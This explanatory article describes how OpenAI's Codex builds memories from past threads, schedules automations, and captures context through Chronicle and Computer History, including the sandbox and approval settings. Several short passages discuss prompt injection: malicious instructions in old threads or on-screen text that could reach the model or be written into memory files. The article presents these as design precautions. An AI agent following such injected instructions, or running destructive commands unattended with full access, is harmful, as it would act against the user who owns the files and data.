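# Memory and proactive task suggestions in OpenAI's Codex

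## What did OpenAI add to Codex in April 2026?

Codex is OpenAI's AI agent for software development. A user describes a change in ordinary language, and Codex reads the relevant files, edits them, runs commands and reports what it did. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI released a large update to the Codex desktop app, which included features for work that continues beyond a single conversation. Codex gained a memory that carries information from one conversation to another, and its scheduled jobs could now return to an old conversation with the earlier context intact. The app also began to suggest tasks without being asked.

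### The working parts of Codex

An "agent" here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, Codex calls the model, performs the actions indicated by its output (such as opening a file, changing it or running a test), and repeats this until the task is complete or the user cancels it. People can start Codex from the desktop app, a terminal or a code editor extension, or in the cloud.

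A *thread* is a single conversation with Codex. It contains the user's prompts and the model outputs and tool calls that follow. A thread can include many prompts, such as a request to build a feature and then a request to write tests for it. A local thread runs on the user's machine and works with the files there, while a cloud thread runs in an isolated environment with a copy of the project.

Letting software run commands on a computer is risky, so local threads run in a *sandbox*, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what Codex can access. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* from March 2026, the sandbox typically confines Codex to the current project's workspace, and network access is off by default. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user before it acts.

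Much of the information people need for their daily work is outside the project folder, in chat messages, e-mail and shared documents. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a standard way to connect an AI model to such outside data and tools. A *plugin* is an installable package that can combine MCP servers (programs that provide tools to the model), connections to apps such as Slack or Gmail, and "skills" (reusable instructions for a type of task).

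All this work counts toward a *usage limit*, the amount of Codex work that a subscription covers within a period. OpenAI measures usage over two windows, five hours and one week, according to *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. How much a task uses depends on the model, the task's complexity and the amount of context, so a long-running task can use far more than a short request.

### Why users had to repeat themselves

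Apart from what it learned in training, a language model can use only the text in its *context window*, the limited amount of material it can process at one time. Everything in a thread has to fit into that window. A new thread starts with only the prompt, any files the user attaches, and standing instructions.

Suppose that on Monday Codex spends twenty minutes working out that a project's tests fail unless a certain database is running. In a new thread on Tuesday, Codex doesn't have that finding, so it has to work it out again or the user has to explain it. Codex can recover some facts by reading the code, which takes time and adds to usage, but the code often doesn't record a user's preferred software libraries or a decision the team made in a meeting.

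The usual remedy was, and still is, a file called AGENTS.md, which Codex loads automatically when it starts work. People write and maintain this file, so a lesson carries over to the next thread only if someone makes sure it is written down. In its manual, OpenAI recommends that the file cover the project's layout, build and test commands, the team's conventions, any prohibitions, and the criteria for a finished task. A user can keep one file for personal defaults, another for a whole project and more for subfolders. Where they conflict, the file closest to the current folder takes precedence. OpenAI also advises users to keep the file short and, when Codex makes the same mistake twice, to ask it for a retrospective and then update AGENTS.md.

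The desktop app also has a box for custom instructions, which is a more convenient way to use the same mechanism. Editing the box changes the user's personal AGENTS.md, according to OpenAI's *Codex app settings*.

Users could also continue an old thread with another prompt, which preserves its context. But on longer tasks, Codex may "compact" the thread by summarizing the relevant information and discarding details that appear less relevant, which may include something the user needs later. The context also stays within that thread, so someone who fixes a bug in one thread and starts a new feature in another still has to manually transfer what they learned.

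### Memory, automations and suggestions

OpenAI's April announcement, *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), put memory, scheduling and morning suggestions under one heading, "Carry work forward over time". Press coverage often grouped them too. eWeek's *OpenAI Expands Codex Into AI ‘Super-App’ for Millions of Developers*, for example, covered all three under "Persistence and memory". The features are connected, but they serve different purposes, and a user might reasonably want one without the others.

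*Memory* stores what Codex has learned. OpenAI released it as a preview and described its contents as personal preferences, corrections and "information that took time to gather", a description that fits the database in the example above. The feature's documentation page, *Memories*, also lists recurring workflows, project conventions, known pitfalls and the "tech stack", meaning the languages and tools that a project uses. OpenAI said that memory would make later tasks faster and bring them to a quality that had previously required extensive custom instructions, but it published no measurements with that claim. It still asks teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or other written documentation, and to treat memories as a helpful aid to recall. Memory changes what Codex has available once a task begins, but does not start tasks by itself.

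*Automations*, which run work on a schedule without a new prompt each time, existed before April. The April update let them reuse an existing thread and its accumulated context. OpenAI said Codex could now also schedule future work for itself and resume a long task, "potentially across days or weeks". It said teams were using automations to merge open pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review or approval) and to keep up with fast-moving conversations in Slack, Gmail and Notion.

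*Context-aware suggestions* appear when a user starts Codex or returns to it. They propose follow-ups and tasks that the user may want to resume. Codex draws them from the user's projects, connected plugins and memory.

Suppose a reviewer always objects to long functions in a user's pull requests. With memory, Codex can take that objection into account in a new thread, before the reviewer raises it again. With an automation, Codex checks every hour whether the reviewer has replied, because the user set up that check. With a suggestion, Codex proposes, without being asked, that the user deal with unanswered comments when they open the app.

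In OpenAI's example, Codex finds open comments in Google Docs that need the user's attention, pulls relevant context from Slack, Notion and the codebase, and then presents a prioritized list of actions. The comments are the candidate tasks, and the other sources provide the background needed to judge which comment matters most. OpenAI names memory as a source for suggestions in general but gives it no specific part in this example. Memory could plausibly help with the ranking, for instance if Codex had noted which project the user treats as urgent. Most of the information in the example comes through plugins, so if the user had connected none of these services, Codex would have only the projects and its memory to draw on.

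In the example, Codex also only produces a list, without answering the comments or changing the documents. A user could get something similar from an automation by writing an instruction to review the comments and scheduling it for nine each morning. But the user would have to recognize in advance that the check is worth making, whereas a suggestion can bring up something the user had forgotten or never noticed.

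The same release let Codex operate other applications on a Mac with its own cursor ("computer use"), gave the app a built-in browser and image generation, and added more than 90 plugins. OpenAI began the rollout that day for desktop app users signed in with ChatGPT, but withheld memory and suggestions, which it called "personalization features", from customers on its Enterprise and Edu plans and from users in the EU and UK.

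### From plugins in March to Europe in June

The suggestions depended on plugins, which Codex had gained three weeks earlier. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI at One Year*, an article on a personal site about Codex, dates the plugin launch to 26 March and counts more than 20 plugins from OpenAI, including ones for Slack, Gmail, Notion and Google Drive. Codex could therefore already connect to the outside services in OpenAI's example before it began to propose tasks from them.

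On 19 March, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI planned to merge ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas, into one desktop "superapp". Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, referred to the plan at the April press briefing. "We're building the super app out in the open," he said, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app*. He described the April release as one for developers, with a broader audience to follow. The example of comments in Google Docs already applies to many people who never write code.

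On 20 April, four days after the launch, OpenAI added Chronicle, an optional feature that uses recent content from the user's screen to improve Codex's memories, as Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* reported. Memory and Chronicle reached the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland in June, according to *Now in Europe*, a post on OpenAI's community forum that reproduces the company's changelog.

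At the April launch, OpenAI said more than 3 million developers used Codex each week. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users by 2 June, about 20 percent of them knowledge workers rather than developers. 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives an October figure of over 40 million people a week. That figure combines Codex with ChatGPT Work, a newer OpenAI product, and comes from a summary line labelled "AI-generated". It doesn't show how many people use Codex itself, or how many have turned on memory or look at the suggestions.

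### Codex inside the ChatGPT desktop app

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced the new app, which has three parts. Chat is for ordinary conversation, Work is an agent for longer projects such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations, and Codex is still the agent for software development and technical work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, Codex is a separate view that users select from a menu, and its history stays separate from ChatGPT's. On plans with shared allowances, Work and Codex use the same allowance.

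In the merger, a regular update turned the Codex app into the new ChatGPT app, and the previous ChatGPT app became ChatGPT Classic, as OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* explains. Vaughan (2026), in *After the Merger*, found that the renamed Mac program still had the internal identifier "com.openai.codex". Users' AGENTS.md files and settings carried over unchanged. The terminal version kept its name, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes*, a collection of the company's update notices, lists a new release, version 0.173.0, on 1 December.

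OpenAI has changed some of its terminology since April. Its help pages now list "Scheduled Tasks" beside Memories and often call a thread a "chat", although other notices still use "automations" and "threads". At least part of the Codex documentation is now on a site called ChatGPT Learn. Since 29 September, Codex Cloud has let people with eligible plans start and continue coding tasks from a desktop computer, the web or a phone.

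OpenAI has also released two features that are easy to confuse with the April suggestions. Composer predictions, a beta that OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* dates to 9 October, draft the user's next message in the current Codex thread but do not bring up tasks from elsewhere. Dots, which OpenAI introduced in late September and expanded worldwide on 2 December, are always-on assistants in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. A dot can start or manage a task in Codex, and that task counts toward the user's plan allowance, but dots are a separate product with their own settings and availability.

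## How does Codex turn past sessions into memories?

Codex saves each thread as a *rollout*, a record that includes the user's prompts, the model's replies and the results of the commands it ran. Rollouts are too long to load into every new thread, and most of their content isn't useful later. The memory feature condenses many rollouts into a few text files that later threads can read.

OpenAI publishes the code that turns past sessions into memories. As of 27 April 2026, eleven days after the launch, the README (the file that explains the code) describes a two-phase pipeline. In Phase 1, a model reads individual old threads and writes a note about each one. In Phase 2, an agent merges the notes from many threads into one shared set of files, a step OpenAI calls *consolidation*.

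### When the pipeline runs

Codex writes memories after the user starts a new session, rather than as soon as a thread ends. It processes older threads in the background while the user works in the new session.

The new session has to meet four conditions. The user must have memory turned on, and Codex must be able to open the local database where it tracks threads. The session can't be "ephemeral", meaning a temporary one that leaves no saved thread. It also can't belong to a *sub-agent*, a helper that Codex starts for part of a larger task. Without this rule, one large task with ten helpers could set off the pipeline ten times.

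*Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, a Chinese-language code walk-through, places the start slightly later, after a new turn (a prompt and the work that follows it) begins. The difference rarely matters, because someone who finishes a thread on Friday and next uses Codex on Monday gets no new memories over the weekend either way. Codex can also skip a round of memory generation when the user is close to a usage limit, according to OpenAI's *Memories* page.

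### Phase 1: a note for each thread

Codex begins by choosing which threads to process. Under the defaults in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, a thread qualifies if it is no more than 30 days old and has been idle for at least six hours. Codex processes at most 16 threads per startup.

The six-hour wait is meant to keep Codex from summarizing work that is still in progress. OpenAI seems to have shortened it during development. A design plan reproduced on a page titled *Agent IDE* sets the wait at 12 hours, and Vaughan (2026), in *Memory Lifecycle Management*, still listed more than 12 hours as the recommended value the day before the launch. A shorter wait produces memories sooner but makes Codex more likely to summarize a thread the user hasn't finished with. Users can choose any value from 1 to 48 hours.

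Codex also skips threads that didn't come from interactive use and threads that were short-lived. If a user asks one quick question, corrects the answer and leaves, that thread may never produce a memory.

Codex marks each chosen thread as taken in the database so that a second Codex window doesn't process it too. It then strips the rollout down to the parts that matter for memory and sends them to a model. Codex processes up to eight threads at once by default, according to *Codex CLI Memory Internals* (Vaughan, 2026). Vaughan found in the code that the model in April was gpt-5.1-codex-mini, though users can pick a different one.

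For each thread, the model returns a detailed memory and a short summary, and it can add a brief label for the file name. In the earlier example of tests that fail without a certain database, the detailed memory might record which database the tests needed, how to start it and which error message pointed to the cause. The summary might record only that Codex got the tests to pass by starting the database.

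The model can also return nothing, which Codex counts as a success because many threads contain nothing worth keeping. If an attempt fails, for instance because the connection drops, Codex retries the thread after a delay.

Codex filters the model's text to remove secrets such as passwords and access keys before storing it in the memory files. However, a model has already processed any secrets in the original thread while the user was working in it. OpenAI doesn't claim that the filter catches everything, and it advises users to review their memory files before sharing the folder.

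OpenAI gives few details about how the filter recognizes a secret. Codex also redacts text when users share a copy of a chat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), that feature removes "known secret patterns", but other sensitive content may remain. If the memory filter works the same way, it would catch an access key in a standard format more reliably than a password mentioned in an ordinary sentence, and it would probably miss a client's name or an unannounced product.

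### Phase 2: one set of files

Once the notes are in the database, Codex tries to take a *lock*, a database entry that allows only one consolidation at a time. The lock expires after an hour, according to Vaughan, and Codex keeps renewing it while it works. If the program crashes halfway through, the lock blocks later attempts for at most an hour.

Codex then selects the notes to keep, up to 256 by default, and writes them into a folder on the user's machine, normally `~/.codex/memories/`. This step doesn't require a model. The detailed memories go into one file, newest first, and each short summary gets its own file. Codex deletes the summary files for threads that are no longer selected.

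Next, Codex uses git, a program that records successive versions of a set of files, to compare the folder with the version left by the last successful consolidation. If nothing has changed, Codex stops there without running a model. Otherwise, it writes the differences to a temporary file and starts the consolidation agent, which reads that file to see which notes are new, changed or gone.

The consolidation agent is a Codex sub-agent that can write files on the user's machine but has no network access. It doesn't ask the user for approval, and it can't start other agents. Blocking network access is a sensible precaution, because an old thread may contain text from web pages or messages that strangers wrote. If the agent followed a malicious instruction in a note, it could still write something harmful into the memory files, but it couldn't send them to anyone over the network.

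The agent follows a long prompt that specifies what to write. According to *Memory Writing Agent*, a published copy of that prompt, the memories should help future agents understand the user without repeated instructions, solve similar tasks with fewer tool calls and less reasoning, and avoid known pitfalls. In April, Vaughan found that Codex used gpt-5.3-codex, a larger model than the one that reads individual threads, for this step, with reasoning set to medium.

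When the agent succeeds, Codex deletes the temporary file of differences, then saves the folder's new state as the baseline for the next comparison. If it didn't delete the file first, text just removed from memory would remain in that file or in git's leftover data.

OpenAI changed parts of this phase shortly before or around the launch. In a March version of the README, OpenAI's *Memories Pipeline (Core)* (2026), Codex decided whether to consolidate by checking for new notes since the last consolidation. By late April, it checked for any change in the files. Under the newer rule, a note expiring should be enough to start the agent, even if the user has produced nothing new.

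Codex doesn't necessarily consolidate memories after every Phase 1 run. After a successful consolidation, it waits several hours before the next one, according to *Self-improvement*, a chapter of an online guide to the software around AI agents. The wait avoids rerunning a model over a small amount of new material, but it also delays that material's consolidation.

### Why there are two phases

OpenAI gives two reasons for the split. Codex can summarize each thread without information from the others, so it can process many threads in parallel. But only one process at a time can safely change the shared files.

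Suppose two Codex windows are open and each adds a line to the same memory file. If both read the file before either saves, whichever saves last erases the other's line. A lock makes the second window wait until the first has finished, so the second starts from a file that already includes the first window's line.

The split has other advantages that OpenAI doesn't mention in its explanation. If the model fails on one thread, Codex has to repeat only that thread. A small model can do most of the reading while a stronger one merges the notes. Having the notes side by side also makes it easier to spot contradictions between threads, for instance when a project switched testing tools between them.

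A model rewrites a fact twice before a later thread can use it, and either rewrite can drop a qualification. For example, "Use the old server for the March report" could become "use the old server" in the note, and then a general preference in the shared files. Codex may be able to catch such errors if it reads the summary files from individual threads.

### What Codex reads in a new thread

After consolidation, the memory folder contains files with different levels of detail.

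| File or folder | What it contains | When Codex uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `memory_summary.md` | A short overview of what Codex has learned | Loaded every time |
| `MEMORY.md` | The merged memories in more detail | Looked up when the overview isn't enough |
| `rollout_summaries/` | One short summary for each selected thread | Looked up for evidence about a particular thread |
| `skills/` | Reusable procedures for recurring tasks | Looked up when a similar task comes up |
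| `raw_memories.md` | The detailed notes from Phase 1, newest first | Mainly as material for consolidation |

The prompt for the consolidation agent calls this arrangement "progressive disclosure", meaning that Codex loads a little at first and more when a task requires it. Codex does this because the context window is limited. A few hundred detailed notes would take up space that the model needs for the code and the conversation, and most of them would be irrelevant to the task.

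When a new thread begins, Codex adds the overview and instructions for using the memory folder to the model's input. The user doesn't see this as a message in the conversation. If the user then asks Codex to fix a project's tests, and the overview mentions notes on that project's test database, Codex can search `MEMORY.md` for the details. If it needs the exact commands from last time, it can read the summary of the thread in which it solved the problem.

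The model sees facts in the overview from the start, but a fact that appears only in `MEMORY.md` helps only if the model decides to search for it, and it has less reason to search when the overview contains no hint. AGENTS.md doesn't depend on such a search, which is a practical reason for OpenAI's advice to keep binding rules there.

All projects share one memory folder. The plan in *Agent IDE* ruled out a separate store for each working directory. Sharing makes sense for personal habits, such as a preference for short explanations, which apply everywhere. But a fact about one project has to be labeled as such in the files, or Codex may apply it to another project where it is wrong.

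Codex doesn't copy the folder to the user's other computers. Mem0's *How memory works in Codex* points out that a second laptop or a fresh server starts with no memories and has to build its own. Mem0 sells memory software for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in this gap, but its description fits OpenAI's account of memories as local files that Codex generates on the machine.

### How Codex decides what to forget

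Codex records how many times each note has been used and when it was last used. OpenAI doesn't define a "use" in the README, but the code that handles reading also extracts citations of memories from the model's output, so these citations probably raise the count.

At each consolidation, Codex first excludes notes it hasn't used in the last 30 days, a window users can set from 0 to 365 days. If it has never used a note, it counts from the date it generated the note, so that new notes aren't excluded before Codex has had time to use them. It then ranks the remaining notes by use count, breaks ties in favor of the more recent date, and keeps the top notes, up to 256 by default. Users can raise that limit to 4,096.

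Suppose that the window is 30 days but there is room for only two notes.

| Note | Uses | Last used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 20 days ago | Stays, in first place |
| B | 2 | Yesterday | Stays, in second place |
| C | 0 | Never (written today) | Drops out for lack of room |
| D | 9 | 45 days ago | Drops out before the ranking |

D has the most uses, but it is outside the window, so Codex doesn't rank it. B is more recent than A, but A ranks higher because use count comes before recency. C is the newest, but Codex has never used it, so any note within the window that has been used even once ranks above it.

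The result can change without any new activity. If Codex uses none of these notes for another eleven days, A will have gone 31 days without use and will drop out. C, by then eleven days old, can take the free place next to B if its entry is still in the database.

With the actual default of 256 places, C would normally have one. A user would have to produce eight or nine notes a day for a month to fill them all, or somewhat fewer if many older notes remain in use. At that pace, the ranking favors older notes, because a note needs to be used to rank well and Codex can hardly use a note that never makes it into the files.

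The 30-day window also applies equally to every kind of note, which *The Memory Architecture Playbook* (Vaughan, 2026) criticized in August, when 30 days was still the default. A procedure that a team needs once a quarter expires on the same schedule as a passing remark about formatting, even though the procedure may have taken hours to work out.

After Codex drops a note, the fact it recorded can remain in other files. Codex deletes the thread's summary file and removes the note from `raw_memories.md`, but it leaves `MEMORY.md`, the overview and the skills for the consolidation agent to edit. The deletion appears in the agent's list of differences, and the agent should remove whatever depended on that note. It might miss a sentence, or keep it because another note supports it. Even when no notes remain in the selection, the code doesn't clear these merged files itself.

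The March version kept the files of removed threads for one more round so that the agent could consult them while deciding what to delete. Since April, Codex has deleted these files immediately, and the agent relies on the differences to see what was there. In both versions, forgetting mainly keeps the files short and relevant, and users can't count on the 30-day window to remove a particular piece of information.

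### Why a correction may not appear at once

Suppose a user's JavaScript project installs its libraries with a program called pnpm. On Monday at 10:00, Codex uses a similar program, npm, and the user writes "use pnpm, not npm". Codex follows the correction for the rest of the thread because the message is in its context. The user finishes at 11:00.

At 14:00 the user starts a second thread, which triggers the pipeline. Codex skips the morning's thread because it has been idle for only three hours. Codex may well use npm again unless the project's files show that the project uses pnpm.

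At 18:00 the user starts a third thread. The morning's thread has now been idle for seven hours, so it qualifies. In the background, a model writes a note about it and the consolidation agent merges the note into the shared files. But Codex loaded the third thread's overview when the thread began, before the update. It could still find the correction later by searching `MEMORY.md`, though nothing in the old overview would prompt that search.

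On Tuesday at 9:00 the user opens a fourth thread. Codex loads the new overview and, if the agent put the preference there, uses pnpm from the start. Even in this fairly smooth case, the correction takes 23 hours to carry over to a new thread, and two threads in between run without it.

It can easily take longer. If Codex had already consolidated some older notes at 14:00, the pause of several hours might still be in force at 18:00, and the correction would have to wait for Tuesday's session to reach the shared files. If the user asked another question in the morning's thread at 16:00, the six hours would start again. Codex might also skip a round if the user's allowance is low.

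The correction might also never reach a later session. The first model could leave it out of the note, particularly if the thread was long and mostly about something else. The agent could put it only in `MEMORY.md`, where Codex doesn't look it up. There may also be an older note that the project uses npm, with a higher use count because Codex relied on it many times. Both notes would fit within the 256 places, so the agent would have to notice the conflict and decide that the newer one is right. The raw notes are ordered newest first, which helps somewhat.

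A user who wants a correction to apply in the next thread can add a line to AGENTS.md, which takes effect without any of these steps. Memory is more useful for corrections that users don't get around to writing down.

### Chronicle: memories from the screen

The pipeline can only learn from what happens inside Codex. If a user reads a design document in a browser and discusses it in Slack, no rollout contains any of that, and the user has to explain it when they start a thread. To capture this kind of context, Chronicle built memories from the user's screen until OpenAI replaced it in August.

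While Chronicle was running, it saved screenshots in a temporary folder on the Mac. It periodically started an ephemeral Codex session to summarize recent activity. According to OpenAI's documentation page, *Chronicle*, that session could process selected screenshots, text extracted from them by character-recognition software, the capture times and local file paths. Chronicle stored the resulting notes on the Mac in Markdown, a plain-text format, in a folder next to the main memories.

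Storage was local, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* reports that the selected screen images went to OpenAI's servers, where a model turned them into notes. OpenAI said it didn't keep the images after processing unless the law required it, and didn't use them for training.

When Codex used a note in a later thread, it included the relevant text in the model's context, and OpenAI could use that text to improve its models if the user's ChatGPT settings allowed it. Information from the screen could therefore end up in training data through a note, even though the image itself could not.

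On the Mac, Chronicle deleted screen captures once they were more than six hours old. OpenAI described this as happening "while Chronicle is running", so captures may have stayed longer if the user quit the app before then. The notes lasted longer than the captures, and The Next Web described them as persisting indefinitely. But OpenAI's README from the following week includes a cleanup step for old files from memory "extensions", and Chronicle's notes were in the extensions folder. Individual notes may therefore have expired eventually, while anything the consolidation agent had already copied into the main files could remain.

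The notes were unencrypted, and OpenAI warned that other programs on the computer could read them. Users could open the notes, edit them to remove information, or delete a file to make Codex forget its contents. OpenAI asked users not to add information by hand.

When a better source than the notes existed, such as a Slack conversation or Google document that had been on the screen, Codex used Chronicle to work out which source the user meant and then opened it directly. For example, if a user wrote "fix the problem from that message", Codex could use the notes to identify the message and then read its current version instead of relying on a summary of an old screenshot.

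Chronicle was available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers who had memory turned on and used a Mac with one of Apple's own chips and macOS 14 or later. They also had to grant the macOS permissions Screen Recording, which lets an app capture the screen, and Accessibility, which lets it read and operate the controls of other apps. Chronicle was still limited to Pro subscribers and Macs when it reached Europe in June, according to *Now in Europe*.

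Users could stop the captures by choosing "Pause Chronicle" from the Codex icon in the Mac's menu bar, and resume them from the same place. Pausing didn't delete notes that Chronicle had already written. OpenAI recommended pausing before meetings and whenever sensitive material was on the screen, and told users not to record other people without their consent. Chronicle had no access to the microphone or the computer's sound, but its screenshots could show video calls and private messages. OpenAI also warned that Chronicle used up a plan's allowance quickly and made prompt injection more likely, since any text on the screen could reach the model.

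### Computer History, Chronicle's replacement

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, a rebuilt feature that serves both ChatGPT and Codex. According to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*, it records events that macOS makes available through its accessibility functions, such as clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. It does not take screenshots or record private browsing or sound.

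The rest of the process is similar to Chronicle's. The Mac stores the events for up to 48 hours instead of six, and OpenAI's servers turn them into notes. OpenAI says it doesn't retain the events after processing or train on them. The notes are again plain-text files. *Computer History* (Vaughan, 2026) describes them as structured memory files that both products can use in later sessions. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) highlights the combination of recorded keystrokes and unencrypted storage.

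Computer History has given up screenshots, but it evidently still picks up some of what apps display, in addition to the user's keystrokes. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* includes part of a note that the feature made while the writer was working on the article. The note named the document he was editing, the colleague he had exchanged messages with and the screenshot he was about to upload. It also recorded that the upload page showed one item in the queue. The feature produced a file like this every ten minutes, and the one he described was almost 700 words long.

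He asked about his work that day and his conversation with the colleague, and got short, correct answers. He had been using the feature for only a few hours and wrote that he hadn't tested it thoroughly.

Users can limit the collection in more ways than they could with Chronicle. They can choose which apps and websites contribute, and delete single entries or everything from the last ten minutes, hour or day. The MacStories writer first excluded his password managers. Computer History is off by default and still depends on the memory feature, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*.

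It is also open to more people. Pro subscribers can use it, and so can Business and Enterprise customers if an administrator allows it. At launch OpenAI again left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but this time Pro users there waited one week, until 20 August.

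## How does Codex continue a task over days or weeks?

Codex continues a long task in separate runs. When a run ends, the model stops, and the saved thread does nothing until something starts it again. An automation starts it on a schedule. According to OpenAI's *Automations* (2026), a short guide for new users, Codex returns at the scheduled time, does the work and presents the result for review. *Codex Automations for Long-Running Tasks* (2026), a blog guide, says automations are "not about turning Codex into an always-on background agent".

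A task that lasts three weeks is therefore a series of short runs with gaps between them. If Codex checks a deployment (the release of new software to a server) every 15 minutes and the deployment fails two minutes after a check, Codex finds out 13 minutes later. For problems that occur at random times, the average delay is half the interval, or seven and a half minutes.

Codex can also work for long stretches without a schedule. In Goal mode, a regular feature since May, the user sets an objective and Codex works toward it "for hours or even days", according to OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026). OpenAI's white paper *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* gives the example of rewriting a software library in the Rust programming language, using the library's original tests to measure success. Codex can make progress on such a job at any time, whereas an automation makes more sense when the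 work has to wait for something, such as a colleague's reply.

### Standalone and thread automations

A *standalone automation* starts a fresh run each time, with only the saved prompt and Codex's usual standing instructions. OpenAI's documentation page *Automations* recommends this type when each run should be independent or when one automation should cover several projects. Runs with findings appear in an inbox called Triage, and Codex automatically archives runs with nothing to report.

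One of OpenAI's examples is a daily briefing on the last 24 hours of code changes. In another, Codex searches the user's own commits (saved changes) from the past week for one that caused a failure, makes a small fix and runs the narrowest relevant test. If it finds only unrelated failures, it stops. The project's files and history contain nearly everything these jobs need, so the previous day's conversation would add little.

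A *thread automation* resumes an existing thread, so Codex can see what it did and reported before. If a client's e-mail has gone unanswered since morning, a standalone automation that runs hourly would probably report it every time, unless it kept a record of what it had reported. In a thread automation, Codex can see that it has already reported the e-mail and leave it out.

| Job | Better type | Reason |
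|---|---|---|
| Summarize yesterday's code changes | Standalone | The project's history contains the information |
| Check five projects for outdated libraries | Standalone | One automation can run on several projects |
| Wait for a long test run and fix any failures | Thread | Codex needs to know what it was testing and why |
| Follow a code review until it is finished | Thread | Earlier objections and answers affect the next step |

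### What happens at one wake-up

Suppose Codex is following a code review and the user has scheduled a check for 10:15. At that time, the app runs the saved prompt in the existing thread. The model also receives the thread's context, including the reviewer's earlier objections and the changes Codex made in response. If the thread is long, the model may receive a summary of some of that context.

The thread only contains what was true at the last check, so Codex uses the GitHub plugin to fetch the current comments and test results, and compares them with what it has already handled. The model then judges whether anything new matters. If the reviewer has asked for another change, Codex can make it or ask the user, depending on the prompt. If nothing has happened, it can end the run without a report.

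That judgment depends heavily on the prompt. "Keep an eye on this" may be clear to the user today, but it gives the model little information in two weeks. OpenAI recommends a *durable* prompt, one that explains what to do at each wake-up, how to decide whether anything is important, and when to stop or ask for input.

An automation may report nothing because nothing important happened, because the computer was asleep, or because the connection to a service expired. The app has a pane that lists automations and their runs, so users can check whether the automation has been running.

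For work that lasts weeks, OpenAI suggests in the white paper that users also keep notes outside the conversation, in a folder it calls a "vault". Codex updates files there about people, projects, decisions and unfinished tasks. If the folder is on GitHub, the user can see each change and correct it. These notes are separate from the memories that Codex generates in the background. They may matter more for a busy thread, because Codex writes a memory only after the thread has been idle for six hours. If scheduled runs count as activity, a thread that wakes every 15 minutes around the clock would never be idle that long.

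### How Codex sets its own schedule

Users can create an automation by describing the task and its timing in an ordinary thread, and saying whether the work should stay in that thread or start fresh each time. Codex then drafts the prompt, chooses the type of automation and saves the schedule. It can change these later if the user asks for a different scope or timing.

A skill can also include the scheduling step. In OpenAI's example, a skill for looking after a pull request has Codex set up a recurring check and address any new review feedback it finds. The user asks for help with the pull request once, and the skill's instructions cover the scheduling.

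A thread can have several schedules, and Codex can adjust how often it returns as the task changes. It might check every five minutes until a deployment finishes, look at the error logs the next morning, and then end the automation. This is what OpenAI means by Codex scheduling future work for itself. The model chooses when to run next, but it isn't active between runs.

OpenAI advises users to test a prompt by hand in a regular thread before scheduling it, and then to review the first few scheduled runs. Users may also want to check the saved schedule for an end condition, since a task that made sense during a launch can easily keep running for months afterwards.

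### What an unattended run may do

Automations use the user's default sandbox settings, and there are three modes.

| Sandbox mode | What Codex can do in an unattended run | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files and report on them | Changing files, using the network, operating apps on the computer |
| Workspace-write | Also change files in the workspace | Changing files elsewhere, using the network, operating apps on the computer |
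| Full access | Change files, run commands and use the network without asking | The sandbox blocks none of these |

Users can write rules that allow particular commands to run outside the sandbox. For background work, OpenAI recommends combining workspace-write with such rules rather than granting full access.

In an ordinary thread, Codex can ask the user to approve an action that the sandbox blocks, but an automation may run when nobody is there to answer. According to OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026, automations run with the approval policy "never" wherever an organization's rules allow it. Under this policy, Codex doesn't ask for approval, but it gets no extra permissions. In read-only or workspace-write mode, a forbidden action fails, and Codex has to find another way or report the problem. In full access mode, there is no sandbox or person to stop a bad command.

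OpenAI seems to have changed this in June. The changelog for version 26.609 of the app lists a fix that makes scheduled automations "honor the selected approval mode". If a user has chosen to approve certain actions, an overnight run may therefore stop halfway and wait for an answer. Users can also configure an automatic reviewer, a separate agent that approves or denies eligible requests.

The sandbox doesn't protect the user's unfinished work, because that work is usually inside the workspace that Codex is allowed to change. Suppose a developer is halfway through rewriting a login page when an automation starts fixing a bug in the same file. Codex might overwrite some of the new code, or mistake the half-finished page for the bug.

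In a Git project, the user can avoid this by running a standalone automation in a *worktree*, a second working copy of the project in its own folder. Codex makes its changes there, and the user can review them before deciding whether to bring them into the main copy. Frequent automations can leave many worktrees behind, so OpenAI advises users to archive old runs. In a project without version control, Codex works directly in the project folder.

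### A thread that watches Slack, Gmail and Notion

Suppose a project manager is preparing a product launch. The team talks in a Slack channel, the client writes by e-mail, and the official plan is on a Notion page. She connects the three services as plugins, opens a thread about the launch, and asks Codex to run this prompt there every 15 minutes:

> Check the Slack channel #launch, the client's emails in Gmail, and the Notion page "Launch plan" for anything new since your last check in this thread. Report only a question I need to answer, a changed deadline, or a problem that could delay the launch. Link to the source and draft a reply if one is needed. Do not send messages or edit Notion. If nothing qualifies, end without a report. If the sources disagree about a date, or you can't open one of them, ask me. Stop checking when the Notion page is marked "Launched".

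A similar prompt in OpenAI's white paper has Codex check Slack and Gmail every 30 minutes, research the context and draft replies, but send nothing without approval. Notion is a useful addition because it gives Codex an agreed plan to compare the messages with.

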